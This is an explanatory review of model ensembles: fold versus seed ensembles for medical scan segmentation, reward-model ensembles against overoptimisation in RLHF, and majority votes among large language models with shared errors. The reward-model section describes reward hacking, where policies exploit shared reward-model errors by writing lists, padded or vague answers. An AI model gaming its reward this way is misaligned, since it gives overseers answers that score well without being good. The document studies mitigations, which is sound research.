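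A risk-coverage curve summarises a ranking by plotting risk, the average error of the scans the clinic keeps, against coverage, the share of scans it keeps. In the example, the risk is 0.20 at full coverage and 0.15 at 80%, but 0.60 at 10%, when only J is left. The area under the curve (AURC) is roughly the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Averaging over the ten possible levels gives 0.23 for this ranking, 0.09 for a perfect one and 0.20 for a random one.

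By this measure, the ranking in the example is worse than chance because J remains among the kept scans at every level, even though referring two scans reduced the average error by a quarter. A clinic that knows how many scans it can check should therefore look at the curve at that level as well as the total area. The AURC also falls if the outlines improve and the ranking stays the same, because it measures the error that remains after referral. Zenk and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a clinic cares about the whole system.

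### Different seeds or different folds

Much of the research on segmentation uses the networks trained during cross-validation as an ensemble, which saves training time but changes what disagreement between the networks means. Cross-validation is a procedure for estimating how accurate networks will be on new scans. Researchers often build ensembles this way with nnU-Net, a widely used program that configures a segmentation network for each new dataset. By default, nnU-Net divides the training scans into five parts, called folds, and trains five networks, each on a different set of four folds. It then tests each network on the remaining fold.

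Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Folds*, object that many papers call an ensemble of networks from cross-validation a deep ensemble. They list 14 segmentation studies from 2020 to 2025. Ten used networks from cross-validation, and seven of those called them a deep ensemble. Three others, including the study by Zenk and colleagues, trained all members on the same data with different seeds, and the remaining study varied the loss function. The list came from a literature search and manual screening, so seven out of 14 is not a reliable estimate of how common the mislabelling is across the field.

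Networks from different folds disagree partly because training is random, as networks with different seeds do, but also because each is trained without a different fifth of the data. Suppose only one training scan shows a rare kidney malformation. One of the five networks is trained without that scan, and may draw a different outline from the other four for the next patient with this malformation. The disagreement reflects a gap in that network's training data that a network trained on all the scans would not have.

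Kirscher and colleagues think that variation from the choice of training examples contaminates epistemic uncertainty, while Jain and Bates would count it as part of epistemic uncertainty. Folds are a crude way to measure this variation, because any two of the five networks share three quarters of their training data. We therefore need experiments to find out whether disagreement between networks is more useful for referral with or without this variation.

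Kirscher and colleagues trained five networks with different seeds on all the training data, and five more on 80% each, with the same architecture and settings. They used three datasets in which several experts had outlined every image:

- GoldAtlas has 19 MRI scans of the pelvis, each with outlines by five people.
- CURVAS has 89 CT scans of abdominal organs, with three outlines each.
- RIGA has 749 photographs of the retina, with six outlines each.

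The table gives results on familiar data, with 95% confidence intervals. The Dice score and the AURC compare the ensemble's outline with the experts' consensus. The calibration error is the average gap between the confidence in a voxel's label and the share of experts who chose that label.

| Measure | Dataset | Five folds | Five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice (higher is better) | GoldAtlas | 0.846 (0.746–0.884) | 0.852 (0.743–0.889) |
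| | CURVAS | 0.935 (0.915–0.946) | 0.936 (0.914–0.948) |
| | RIGA | 0.931 (0.926–0.936) | 0.932 (0.927–0.937) |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | GoldAtlas | 0.193 (0.175–0.211) | 0.167 (0.147–0.187) |
| | CURVAS | 0.196 (0.187–0.208) | 0.183 (0.175–0.193) |
| | RIGA | 0.199 (0.195–0.203) | 0.179 (0.177–0.182) |
| AURC (lower is better) | GoldAtlas | 0.097 (0.089–0.138) | 0.093 (0.087–0.139) |
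| | CURVAS | 0.046 (0.039–0.054) | 0.044 (0.038–0.052) |
| | RIGA | 0.057 (0.052–0.062) | 0.055 (0.051–0.059) |

The two kinds of ensemble were about equally accurate. The seed ensembles were better calibrated on all three datasets, and each difference was statistically significant. Their calibration error of 0.17 to 0.18 is still large, so a clinic could not treat the ensemble's confidence as the probability that it is correct.

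Kirscher and colleagues also recommend seeds for detecting failures, but on weaker evidence. The AURC was only 0.002 to 0.004 lower on each dataset, and they mark none of these differences as significant. Better outlines could account for part of the gain. On GoldAtlas, for example, the average error fell by 0.006 before any referral, which is more than the AURC fell.

The networks with different seeds also each had 25% more training data than those in the other ensemble. The two methods differ this way in practice, but as a result the experiment can't distinguish between the effect of disagreement that comes only from the seeds and the effect of better individual networks. A third ensemble, of five networks with different seeds all trained on the same 80% of the data, would have separated the two effects.

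With folds, the map of the ensemble's uncertainty correlated slightly more strongly with the map of where the experts disagreed (0.503 compared with 0.492 on CURVAS, and 0.737 compared with 0.729 on RIGA). The differences in correlation are significant but so small that they would hardly justify choosing folds for this purpose alone. Kirscher and colleagues suggest that variation in the training data can partly mimic differences between experts.

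To test distribution shift, Kirscher and colleagues held out 23 CURVAS patients whose cysts changed the shape of their organs, 95 RIGA photographs from another eye centre, and the four GoldAtlas patients from one hospital site. Neither type of ensemble was consistently better. Compared with the other type, the seed ensemble had an AURC that was 0.026 lower on GoldAtlas and 0.002 lower on CURVAS but 0.043 higher on RIGA. The interval for RIGA runs from 0.117 worse to 0.003 better, so seeds could be considerably worse at the new eye centre. We can infer almost nothing about other hospitals from four GoldAtlas patients.

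Varying only the seeds also takes more computation, because developers usually want cross-validation anyway and must then train the ensemble separately. In Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, one training run took about 29 hours on a powerful graphics processor. Shet and colleagues chose seeds because, after cross-validation, every labelled scan has been in the training data of four of the five networks, so the networks' disagreement on that scan is not a fair test. If the networks differ only in their seeds, the same held-out scans are new to all of them.

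### Degraded scans and scans from other hospitals

Shet and colleagues trained three nnU-Nets with different random seeds to outline brain tumours, and tested them on 271 held-out cases. On ordinary scans the ensemble was only slightly better than one network, with a calibration error of about 0.06 instead of 0.07. They then degraded the scans artificially. With the most uneven brightness, the single network's Dice score fell from 0.900 to 0.882 and its calibration error rose by about 25%, but its uncertainty rose by only about 5%. Disagreement among the three networks rose by 23% in the same test, and by 31% under the strongest blur.

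Disagreement was therefore much more sensitive to poor image quality than the single network's confidence, but it became slightly worse at locating the errors within a scan, with the AUROC for wrong voxels falling from about 0.87 to 0.86. Shet and colleagues used a five-fold ensemble on a separate set of 451 cases. The main problem was small tumours that the networks missed, with 1.6 to 2.5 missed tumour regions per case and 0.3 to 1.1 false ones. The researchers could not test whether disagreement would have flagged these cases.

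A hospital can also build an ensemble from existing programs. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues, 2026) combined five programs that outline the hippocampus, a brain structure that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. The programs used different methods and training populations. Three of them together matched the accuracy of all five, with about 82% lower carbon emissions from computation. Disagreement among the programs helped flag gross failures, and it increased with the severity of motion artefacts in scans of volunteers who nodded on purpose.

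Hémon and colleagues ran the most detailed recent test of referral, using their IMPACT-Seg networks, which outline 126 structures on CT and MRI scans. They tested an ensemble of five networks, one per cross-validation fold, on 247 CT and 253 MRI scans from outside the training collections, including MRI scans from University Hospital Basel. They counted an outline as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.7. The table gives the AUROC for separating failures from acceptable outlines with the three-dimensional version of the network.

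| Warning signal | CT | MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the five fold networks | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Disagreement with a network that sees only five slices at a time | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Small size of the outlined structure | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Entropy of a single network | 0.73 | 0.60 |

A single network's entropy was a worse warning than the size of the structure, which requires no uncertainty estimate. Disagreement among the fold networks added information beyond size, since its AUROC stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 among structures of similar volume. This result shows that fold networks can give useful warnings, but Hémon and colleagues did not train an ensemble with different seeds, so it is unclear which kind is better.

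Reviewing the 20% of structures with the most disagreement would have caught 81% of the failures. If this figure applies to CT and MRI together, a clinician would check about 5,100 of 25,600 structures, or ten per scan. About 3% of the unreviewed structures would be failures, compared with 13% of all structures before review. On average, each scan would still have more than one undetected failure.

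These figures exclude 88 structures that the network missed completely. The method averages disagreement over the region the network outlined, so a structure without an outline has no score and can't be referred. Even if one of the five networks had found the structure, its disagreement with the others would have counted towards whatever label the ensemble gave those voxels. A clinic could catch some of these cases by checking the output against a list of the organs each type of scan should show, though patients who have had an organ removed would trigger false alarms.

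The reference outlines on the CT scans may also favour another program, TotalSegmentator, because some of the outlines seem to be its unedited output. Some of the failures may therefore be differences in outlining convention. The test was retrospective, and no clinician corrected the flagged outlines as part of a patient's care. Hémon and colleagues have not yet validated a threshold for clinical use or tested the warnings on the lower-quality CT scans that hospitals take during radiotherapy.

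## Reward model ensembles under optimisation pressure

Training a language model against a reward model makes the language model more likely to write whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers that it scores highly by mistake. An ensemble of reward models therefore has to work on the inputs most likely to expose its errors. Networks that outline hospital scans don't have this problem, because the scans don't change in response to the networks.

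A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, the reward. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label that records which answer a person preferred. The usual method assumes that the probability of preferring answer y to answer y′ for prompt x is

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the rewards are 2 and 1, the predicted probability is 73%.

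Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an algorithm such as PPO adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its answers earn higher rewards. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and its starting version, to keep the policy from changing too much.

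### Why optimisation finds overrated answers

Suppose a language model writes several equally good answers, and the reward model's errors on them are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average error on a randomly chosen answer is zero, but the answer with the highest reward is the one with the largest error. The same reward model overrates the highest-reward answer more as the number of answers grows, by 1.5 on average with 10 answers and by 3.2 with 1,000.

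RLHF goes further because it changes which answers the language model writes. If the reward model scores long answers slightly too highly, training makes them more common, until the language model writes answers longer than any in the preference data and the reward model has to extrapolate. Training cannot improve the language model without changing its answers, so RLHF produces unfamiliar inputs by design, whereas in the earlier cases they came from outside the system.

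The result is overoptimisation, or reward hacking, in which the reward keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls. The divergence penalty limits this, but it also limits real improvements.

### Pessimistic scoring

An ensemble can help if its members overrate different answers. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train several reward models on the same preferences, usually with different seeds.
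2. Give their rewards a common zero point. The training formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so one member could add 5 to all its rewards for that prompt without changing its predictions. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this with a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair.
3. Score each new answer with every member and combine the rewards.

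*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a constant multiple of the variance across members. The last two are pessimistic because they score an answer below the mean when the members disagree about it.

In this invented example, A is a good answer, B is a bad answer that one member overrates, and C is a bad answer that all members overrate.

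| Answer | True quality | Rewards from five members | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| B | 0 | 0.2, 0.0, 0.1, −0.1, 6.0 | 1.24 | −0.1 | −1.60 |
| C | 0 | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

If the choice is between A and B, the mean selects B because of a single faulty reward, while both pessimistic rules select A. The mean would also have selected A if the fifth member had given B a reward of 4 instead of 6. If C is available, every rule selects it. The members disagree about C exactly as much as they do about A, so no penalty on disagreement can prevent this.

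Eisenstein and colleagues show real examples of both situations. In one, a single ensemble member gave a positive reward to an off-topic answer that the others rated poorly. In the other, all members gave positive rewards to a long-winded answer that didn't address the request.

The three rules are closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them all from one pessimistic formula, which for k members with rewards Rᵢ is

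−β log [(1/k) Σᵢ e^(−Rᵢ/β)].

It approaches the mean when β is large and the minimum when β is close to zero. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The approximation can be poor when one reward is extreme. With β = 1, the full formula gives answer B a reward of 0.27, compared with −1.60 under the variance penalty. The penalty squares the one large deviation, which puts B below its lowest individual reward.

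Most real errors are partly shared, like a mixture of B and C. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally good answers, averaging five members with independent errors reduces the overrating of the selected answer from 3.2 to 1.4. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5, the overrating falls only to 2.5, and adding more members can't bring it below 2.3. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a more general limit in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If the errors average zero and extreme ones are no more common than under a bell curve with variance v, the average overrating of the best of K answers is at most √(2v log K). An ensemble can reduce only the part of v that comes from errors its members don't share.

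### Tests with a simulated human

Having people grade every answer in an overoptimisation experiment would be expensive, so Coste and colleagues followed an earlier design in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human. Their gold model, with 7 billion parameters, labelled pairs of answers, and they trained reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on these labels. They could then score any answer with the gold model and treat that score as its true quality. Human annotators often disagree, so the team also ran the experiments with 25% of the labels wrong.

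Each ensemble had five members, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. They differed only in the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data.

For best-of-n selection, the policy generated up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's rewards still led to overoptimisation, while taking the minimum or penalising variance did not.

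The zero point of a reward is arbitrary, so these percentages are hard to interpret, and win rates are clearer. With noisy labels, the ensembles' choices beat those of a single 44-million-parameter model about 58% of the time. With 1.3-billion-parameter models, the win rate was 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance penalty.

In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules alone reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small divergence penalty, with a weight of 0.01, prevented overoptimisation without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the policy considerably worse.

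Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the ensemble members' scores during training with noisy labels. The variance rose about 2.5-fold when they rewarded the policy with the mean score, but only about 20% when they also penalised variance. Training on the mean had apparently moved the policy towards answers that some members scored too highly.

The sample answers show the effect and its limits. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model named the right one, then repeated several times that it was a major hub. Policies trained with the pessimistic rules repeated themselves less but greatly overstated the distance to the airport, giving it as 43 and 70 miles.

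This design probably understates the problem of shared errors. The members don't learn a consistent mistake from wrong labels scattered through the data, but they can learn one from human labels, because people's errors can follow a pattern, such as a preference for longer answers. The gold model is also a neural network, so the "true" preferences in the experiment may be unusually easy for other networks to learn.

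### Members fine-tuned from one pretrained model

Earlier evidence suggested that disagreement among such ensemble members only weakly predicts their errors. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles on human comparisons of summaries. All members started from the same pretrained language model, but each had its own randomly initialised output layer and was trained on a random half of the data.

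To measure the error exactly, researchers trained one reward model on the full dataset and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from these probabilities and checked whether the members disagreed more where the ensemble was more wrong. The rank correlation between variance and error was about 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in the ranking of errors.

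Disagreement was also too weak a signal to help choose which comparisons people should label. Gleave and Irving selected 4,096 comparisons, picking each as the most informative of 16 random candidates. Whether they measured informativeness by disagreement or by one model's lack of confidence, the resulting reward models were no better than those trained on randomly selected comparisons.

The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so the problem was with using the members' disagreement to estimate uncertainty. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they were all fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. Fine-tuning needs relatively few labels because it stays close to that network, but this also keeps the members close to one another. They suggested pretraining several smaller networks instead of one large one.

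Eisenstein and colleagues tested this idea by pretraining five networks from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The pretraining seed determined each network's starting weights and the sample of text it learned from. The researchers then fine-tuned every network five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that agree with the source.

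The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but they often selected different answers. When two 3-billion-parameter models each chose the best of 16 Reddit summaries, they made the same choice 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% if they did not.

The next table shows the percentage of cases in which a larger reward model scored the selected answer above one from the original policy. Each ensemble averaged the scores of five reward models. The system chose each answer from 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies.

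| Reward models | Summaries, 770M | Summaries, 3B | Assistant, 770M | Assistant, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 79.2 | 85.3 | 75.9 | 77.9 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 81.4 | 87.3 | 77.6 | 80.5 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 85.0 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 81.6 |

Varying the pretraining seed improved results on summaries more than twice as much as varying only the fine-tuning seed. The difference was smaller on assistant replies. A single larger reward model can achieve much of this gain, as with image classifiers. An ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models (3.9 billion parameters in total) did about as well on summaries as one 3-billion-parameter model (85.0% and 85.3%, respectively) and slightly better on assistant replies.

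The choice of combination rule made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. Coste and colleagues, by contrast, found that the pessimistic rules had a clear advantage when labels were noisy.

Reinforcement learning puts more optimisation pressure on the reward models. The table shows the larger reward model's scores for the quality of the assistant's replies after training against the smallest reward models. A weaker divergence penalty lets the policy move farther from its starting point.

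| Weight of divergence penalty | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With one reward model, quality fell as soon as the penalty dropped below 0.1. With an ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds, quality reached a higher peak after more optimisation, but then also fell. With reward models of 3 billion parameters, the same evaluator measured little or no decline. However, this evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members and might have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimisation when they used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on that data, as the evaluator.

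### Errors that all members shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the policies' writing that every member rewarded. In the human preference data for the assistant, about 8% of the answers were lists, and people preferred lists no more often than they rejected them. After RLHF, about half of the policy's answers were lists, both with the full ensemble and with three of its five members on their own.

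With the ensemble, the Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the original post. People only slightly preferred longer summaries, but optimisation greatly exaggerated this preference. On the news task, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that states little is less likely to contradict its source, so all the reward models favoured such summaries. Ensembles brought only small gains on this task, and it hardly mattered which seeds differed between members.

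The members of these ensembles had different pretraining seeds, so separate pretraining was not enough to prevent the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse answers, but that optimisation pushes the policy far from this boundary, into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They recommend methods that directly measure how far an answer is from the preference data.

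### Cheaper ensembles

Pretraining and running several large language models takes a lot of compute, so most later work has tried to reduce the compute that reward model ensembles need, usually by having the members share more.

The simplest approach puts several output heads on one network. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with three heads led to about the same gold reward as three full reward models. Another approach, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the pretrained network and trains a small correction to its weights, called an adapter. Each ensemble member combines the shared network with its own adapter. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which adapters were more effective against reward hacking than linear heads.

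Adapters can still end up too similar. *POETS* (2026) describes this risk for ensembles of policies built on the 8-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-8B, and avoids it by choosing a separate learning rate for the adapters. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains each adapter on a different part of the preference data. It optimises the policies on the preferences without a separate reward model, and combines them pessimistically for each word or word fragment.

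Averaging the members' weights into one model reduces the compute needed for scoring to that of a single reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites WARM, a 2024 method that merges several reward models this way. But the merged model gives only one reward per answer, so disagreement between members can no longer be penalised. Weight averaging also failed for the separately trained image classifiers of Lion and colleagues, so it probably can't merge reward models pretrained with different seeds, which formed the most useful ensembles.

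The broadest comparison on recent models is *RewardUQ* (2026), which tested heads, adapters, dropout and a Bayesian output layer on Qwen3 networks with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (up to 4 billion for adapters and dropout). The score rewarded confident correct preferences and penalised confident wrong ones. No method was consistently the best, and the choice of starting network mattered more than the choice of method. Heads did well on networks already trained on about 26 million preference pairs, while adapters did better on general-purpose networks. Larger networks brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their greater overconfidence. It did not test reinforcement learning, so the ranking might change once a policy optimises against these reward models.

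Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, strengthened the divergence penalty on answers about which ten reward models disagreed, instead of lowering the reward. They trained 80 small policies this way and 80 with ordinary PPO, and their method produced less variable results. They also prove that, in a simplified setting, their method is no more likely than the ordinary one to make the policy worse than it was at the start. The proof assumes that each estimated reward equals the true reward plus random noise with an average of zero, which rules out the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

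Some developers may avoid ensembles altogether. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes them as too resource-intensive to run while training large language models, and instead trains one reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty.

### Shared errors in later work

The finding that ensembles reduce but don't eliminate reward hacking has held, although later papers have cited it more often than retested it. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) cites the finding as a reason to remove specific biases from each reward model. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends combining reward models but adds that overoptimisation has no fully satisfactory solution. Ensembles that use less compute don't address the cause of the remaining reward hacking, since their members share a pretrained network.

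*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) supports the suspicion that pretraining is a source of shared errors. It found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of open language models, even when the reward models were trained on the same preference data. Five reward models built on Llama would therefore probably share Llama's biases. Mixing the two families might cancel some of these biases and takes much less compute than pretraining new networks, but it would not remove biases that both families have.

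Developers now also use already trained language models as judges that supply the reward by grading answers against a list of criteria. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that an ensemble of judges reduces the biases of individual judges but not those they share. It also tests a filter that excludes from training the answers on which the judges disagree most. The filter could discard answers where one judge correctly detects a safety problem that the others miss.

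Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the rewards alone can detect a shared error. The five members gave answer C rewards of about 2, but they would have given the same rewards if C's true quality were 2 and they had made no shared error. Detecting the error therefore requires outside information about quality, such as human ratings or a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

This outside information contains errors too. If a human rates an answer 1 point too low, all five members appear to have overrated it by 1 point, which looks exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab therefore propose using two sources whose errors are independent, such as an exact checking program and a language model from outside the ensemble. The covariance between the members' apparent errors under one source and their apparent errors under the other then reflects only their real errors,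 because the sources' own errors are unrelated.

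## Majority votes among large language models

Reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained network share many errors, but few developers can afford to pretrain several networks just to combine them. Competing companies, however, have already pretrained their own large language models. A user can send a question to several of these models, take the most common answer and treat a split vote as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

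These models are not fully independent, because they learn from much of the same public text and their developers use similar training methods. Some also share a base model. For example, NVIDIA's Llama 3.3 Nemotron is a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.3, and one of the votes described below includes both as separate voters.

### Repeated answers from one model

"Majority vote" can also mean that one model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is chosen. The answers can differ because language models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution. This method, called self-consistency, can remove random errors. But all the answers come from the same weights, so they don't form an ensemble of separately trained networks.

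Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, measured how much difference this makes. Fermi questions ask for rough estimates of quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. The researchers gave 529 of them to 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and collected about 2.5 million answers. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate of 10,000 for a true value of 1,000 is off by 1.

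For each model and question, the error can be split into a part common to all the model's answers and a part that varies from answer to answer. Averaging shrinks only the second part. For the median model, the common part made up 91% of the error variance. The table shows the effective number of voters that the formula gives for 30 answers.

| Source of the answers | Correlation between the errors of two answers | Effective number of 30 answers |
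|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.906 | 1.10 |
| Different models | 0.591 | 1.65 |

For the median model, averaging 30 of its answers reduced error by only 1.7% compared with a single answer. Using different models is better, but even 30 of them would help less than two independent ones.

Every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but for the median model this explained only 17% of the error the models shared. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause either, since removing the 5.5% of questions flagged by an audit changed the models' average error by about 5%.

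Disagreement became a less reliable warning of error when models revised their answers in light of one another's. After five copies of one model were given one another's answers and revised their own twice, the spread among the answers fell by 93%, but the group's error was only 2.1% lower than that of a single answer. An alarm based on disagreement would rarely have sounded, although the answers were nearly as wrong as before.

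Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test closed models, and they switched off extended reasoning, so the numbers may differ for the strongest current systems.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

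| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Almost every pair of models chose the same wrong answer more often than they would have by picking wrong answers at random. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the models are related. Including both in a majority vote would in effect count one vote twice.

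Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs of models had the most similar errors. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer raised the agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture by 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer raised it by only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the regression predicts an agreement rate of 60%. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, it predicts 74%. Choosing the best model from each company therefore gives less variety than one might expect from models made by different companies.

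The comparison with random wrong answers probably overstates how much the models have in common. Exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of all mistakes and the other two attract 15% each, two unrelated models will agree on 54% of their joint mistakes. Errors in the answer key have a similar effect, because accurate models then agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong. Shared mistakes make a vote fail whatever their cause, but using models trained on entirely different text would not help when a wrong option tempts everyone.

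More accurate models can agree more often when both are wrong and still share fewer mistakes. For example, two weak models might both be wrong on 25% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on half of those, or 12.5% of all questions. Two strong models might both be wrong on only 6% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 75% of those, or 4.5% of all questions. However, comparing the answers within each pair would reveal only a quarter of the strong models' joint errors, compared with half of the weak models'.

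Models that make similar errors are also less useful for checking each other. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models by comparing the other models' answers with their own. The graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. The overestimate was larger when both models came from the same company.

In another experiment, 20 models from five companies rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which each of 20 firms picked one of these models at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got none. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been a poor fit, so some agreement among the models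 is appropriate.

### Votes on radiology questions

The leaderboards score all wrong answers alike, but some would do more harm than others. To distinguish them, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, wrote a test of 200 text-only multiple-choice questions about radiology. A radiologist marked an answer option as high-risk if acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement.

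They tested 34 open-weight models in March and April 2026 and combined some of them into four ensembles of three, which they had chosen in advance:

- Medium-sized models: Qwen3-32B, Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Small 3.2.
- Large models: Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1.
- One family: Qwen3 models with 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters.
- Mixed sizes and families: Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Large 3.

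Each ensemble gave the answer that at least two members chose. If all three differed, it took the alphabetically first option.

The ensembles answered the questions under three conditions. In the first, they received only the question and the options. In the second, they also received a clinician's short explanation of the correct answer with one distracting sentence added. In the third, every model received the same passages retrieved from the radiology reference site Radiopaedia.

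Wind and colleagues counted how often all three members chose the same wrong option, which they call synchronized failure. The table's figures are percentages of all questions. The mixed ensemble's rate of unanimous errors is calculated from the reported averages.

| Ensemble | All errors, question only | Unanimous errors, question only | All errors, retrieved passages | Unanimous errors, retrieved passages |
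|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized models | 13.5 | 4.5 | 14.0 | 5.5 |
| Large models | 14.5 | 7.0 | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| One family | 20.0 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 5.5 |
| Mixed sizes and families | 20.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| Average | 17.0 | 5.9 | 14.5 | 6.5 |

If a hospital sent every split vote to a radiologist who always answered correctly, it would avoid about 65% of the errors without retrieval and 55% with it. The unanimous errors would remain, and they would make up a larger share of the unchecked answers than of all answers. For instance, if the models split on 30% of the questions, 8.4% of the unanimous answers would still be wrong without retrieval, though this is substantially lower than the error rate of the vote alone.

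For the large models, retrieval reduced the total number of errors but raised unanimous errors from 7% to 9% of questions. Giving all members the same passages may have led them to the same wrong answer. However, the increase amounts to four of the 200 questions, and in the Qwen ensemble unanimous errors became rarer. Unanimous errors can also be rare because a weak member often makes a different mistake from the others. This may be why the mixed ensemble had few unanimous errors without retrieval despite being wrong on 20% of the questions.

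The ensembles made high-risk errors on 4.5% to 9.5% of questions without further information and on 5.0% to 6.5% with retrieved passages. On average across the four ensembles and three conditions, they made more high-risk errors and were less accurate than their best individual member.

This comparison puts the ensembles at a disadvantage, because nobody knows before the test which member will do best. Without further information, the ensembles' average rate of high-risk errors was 7.4%, compared with 12.0% for all 34 models. But the 34 include some very small models that no hospital would choose, so this second comparison unfairly favors the ensembles. A hospital that has tested several models on its own cases would probably do at least as well with the best of them as with a vote.

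The models' confidence did not help identify high-risk errors. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by having each model answer repeatedly, calculating how often it gave its most common answer, and averaging this share over the three members. In the ensemble of large models, confidence was above 80% for every high-risk error under all three conditions. Self-consistency also helped little, changing average accuracy and the rates of harmful errors by less than one percentage point in a test of eight models.

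Better information made a much larger difference. With the clinician's explanation and the distracting sentence, the ensembles made high-risk errors on only 2% to 3% of questions. This is an upper limit on what better information can achieve, because the clinician knew the correct answer when writing the explanation.

The failures were concentrated in a few questions. On 15 of the 200 questions, more than half of the 34 models made a high-risk error when given no further information. All 34 models got the same question wrong, and 33 of them chose a high-risk option, so no choice of members could have produced a correct vote on it.

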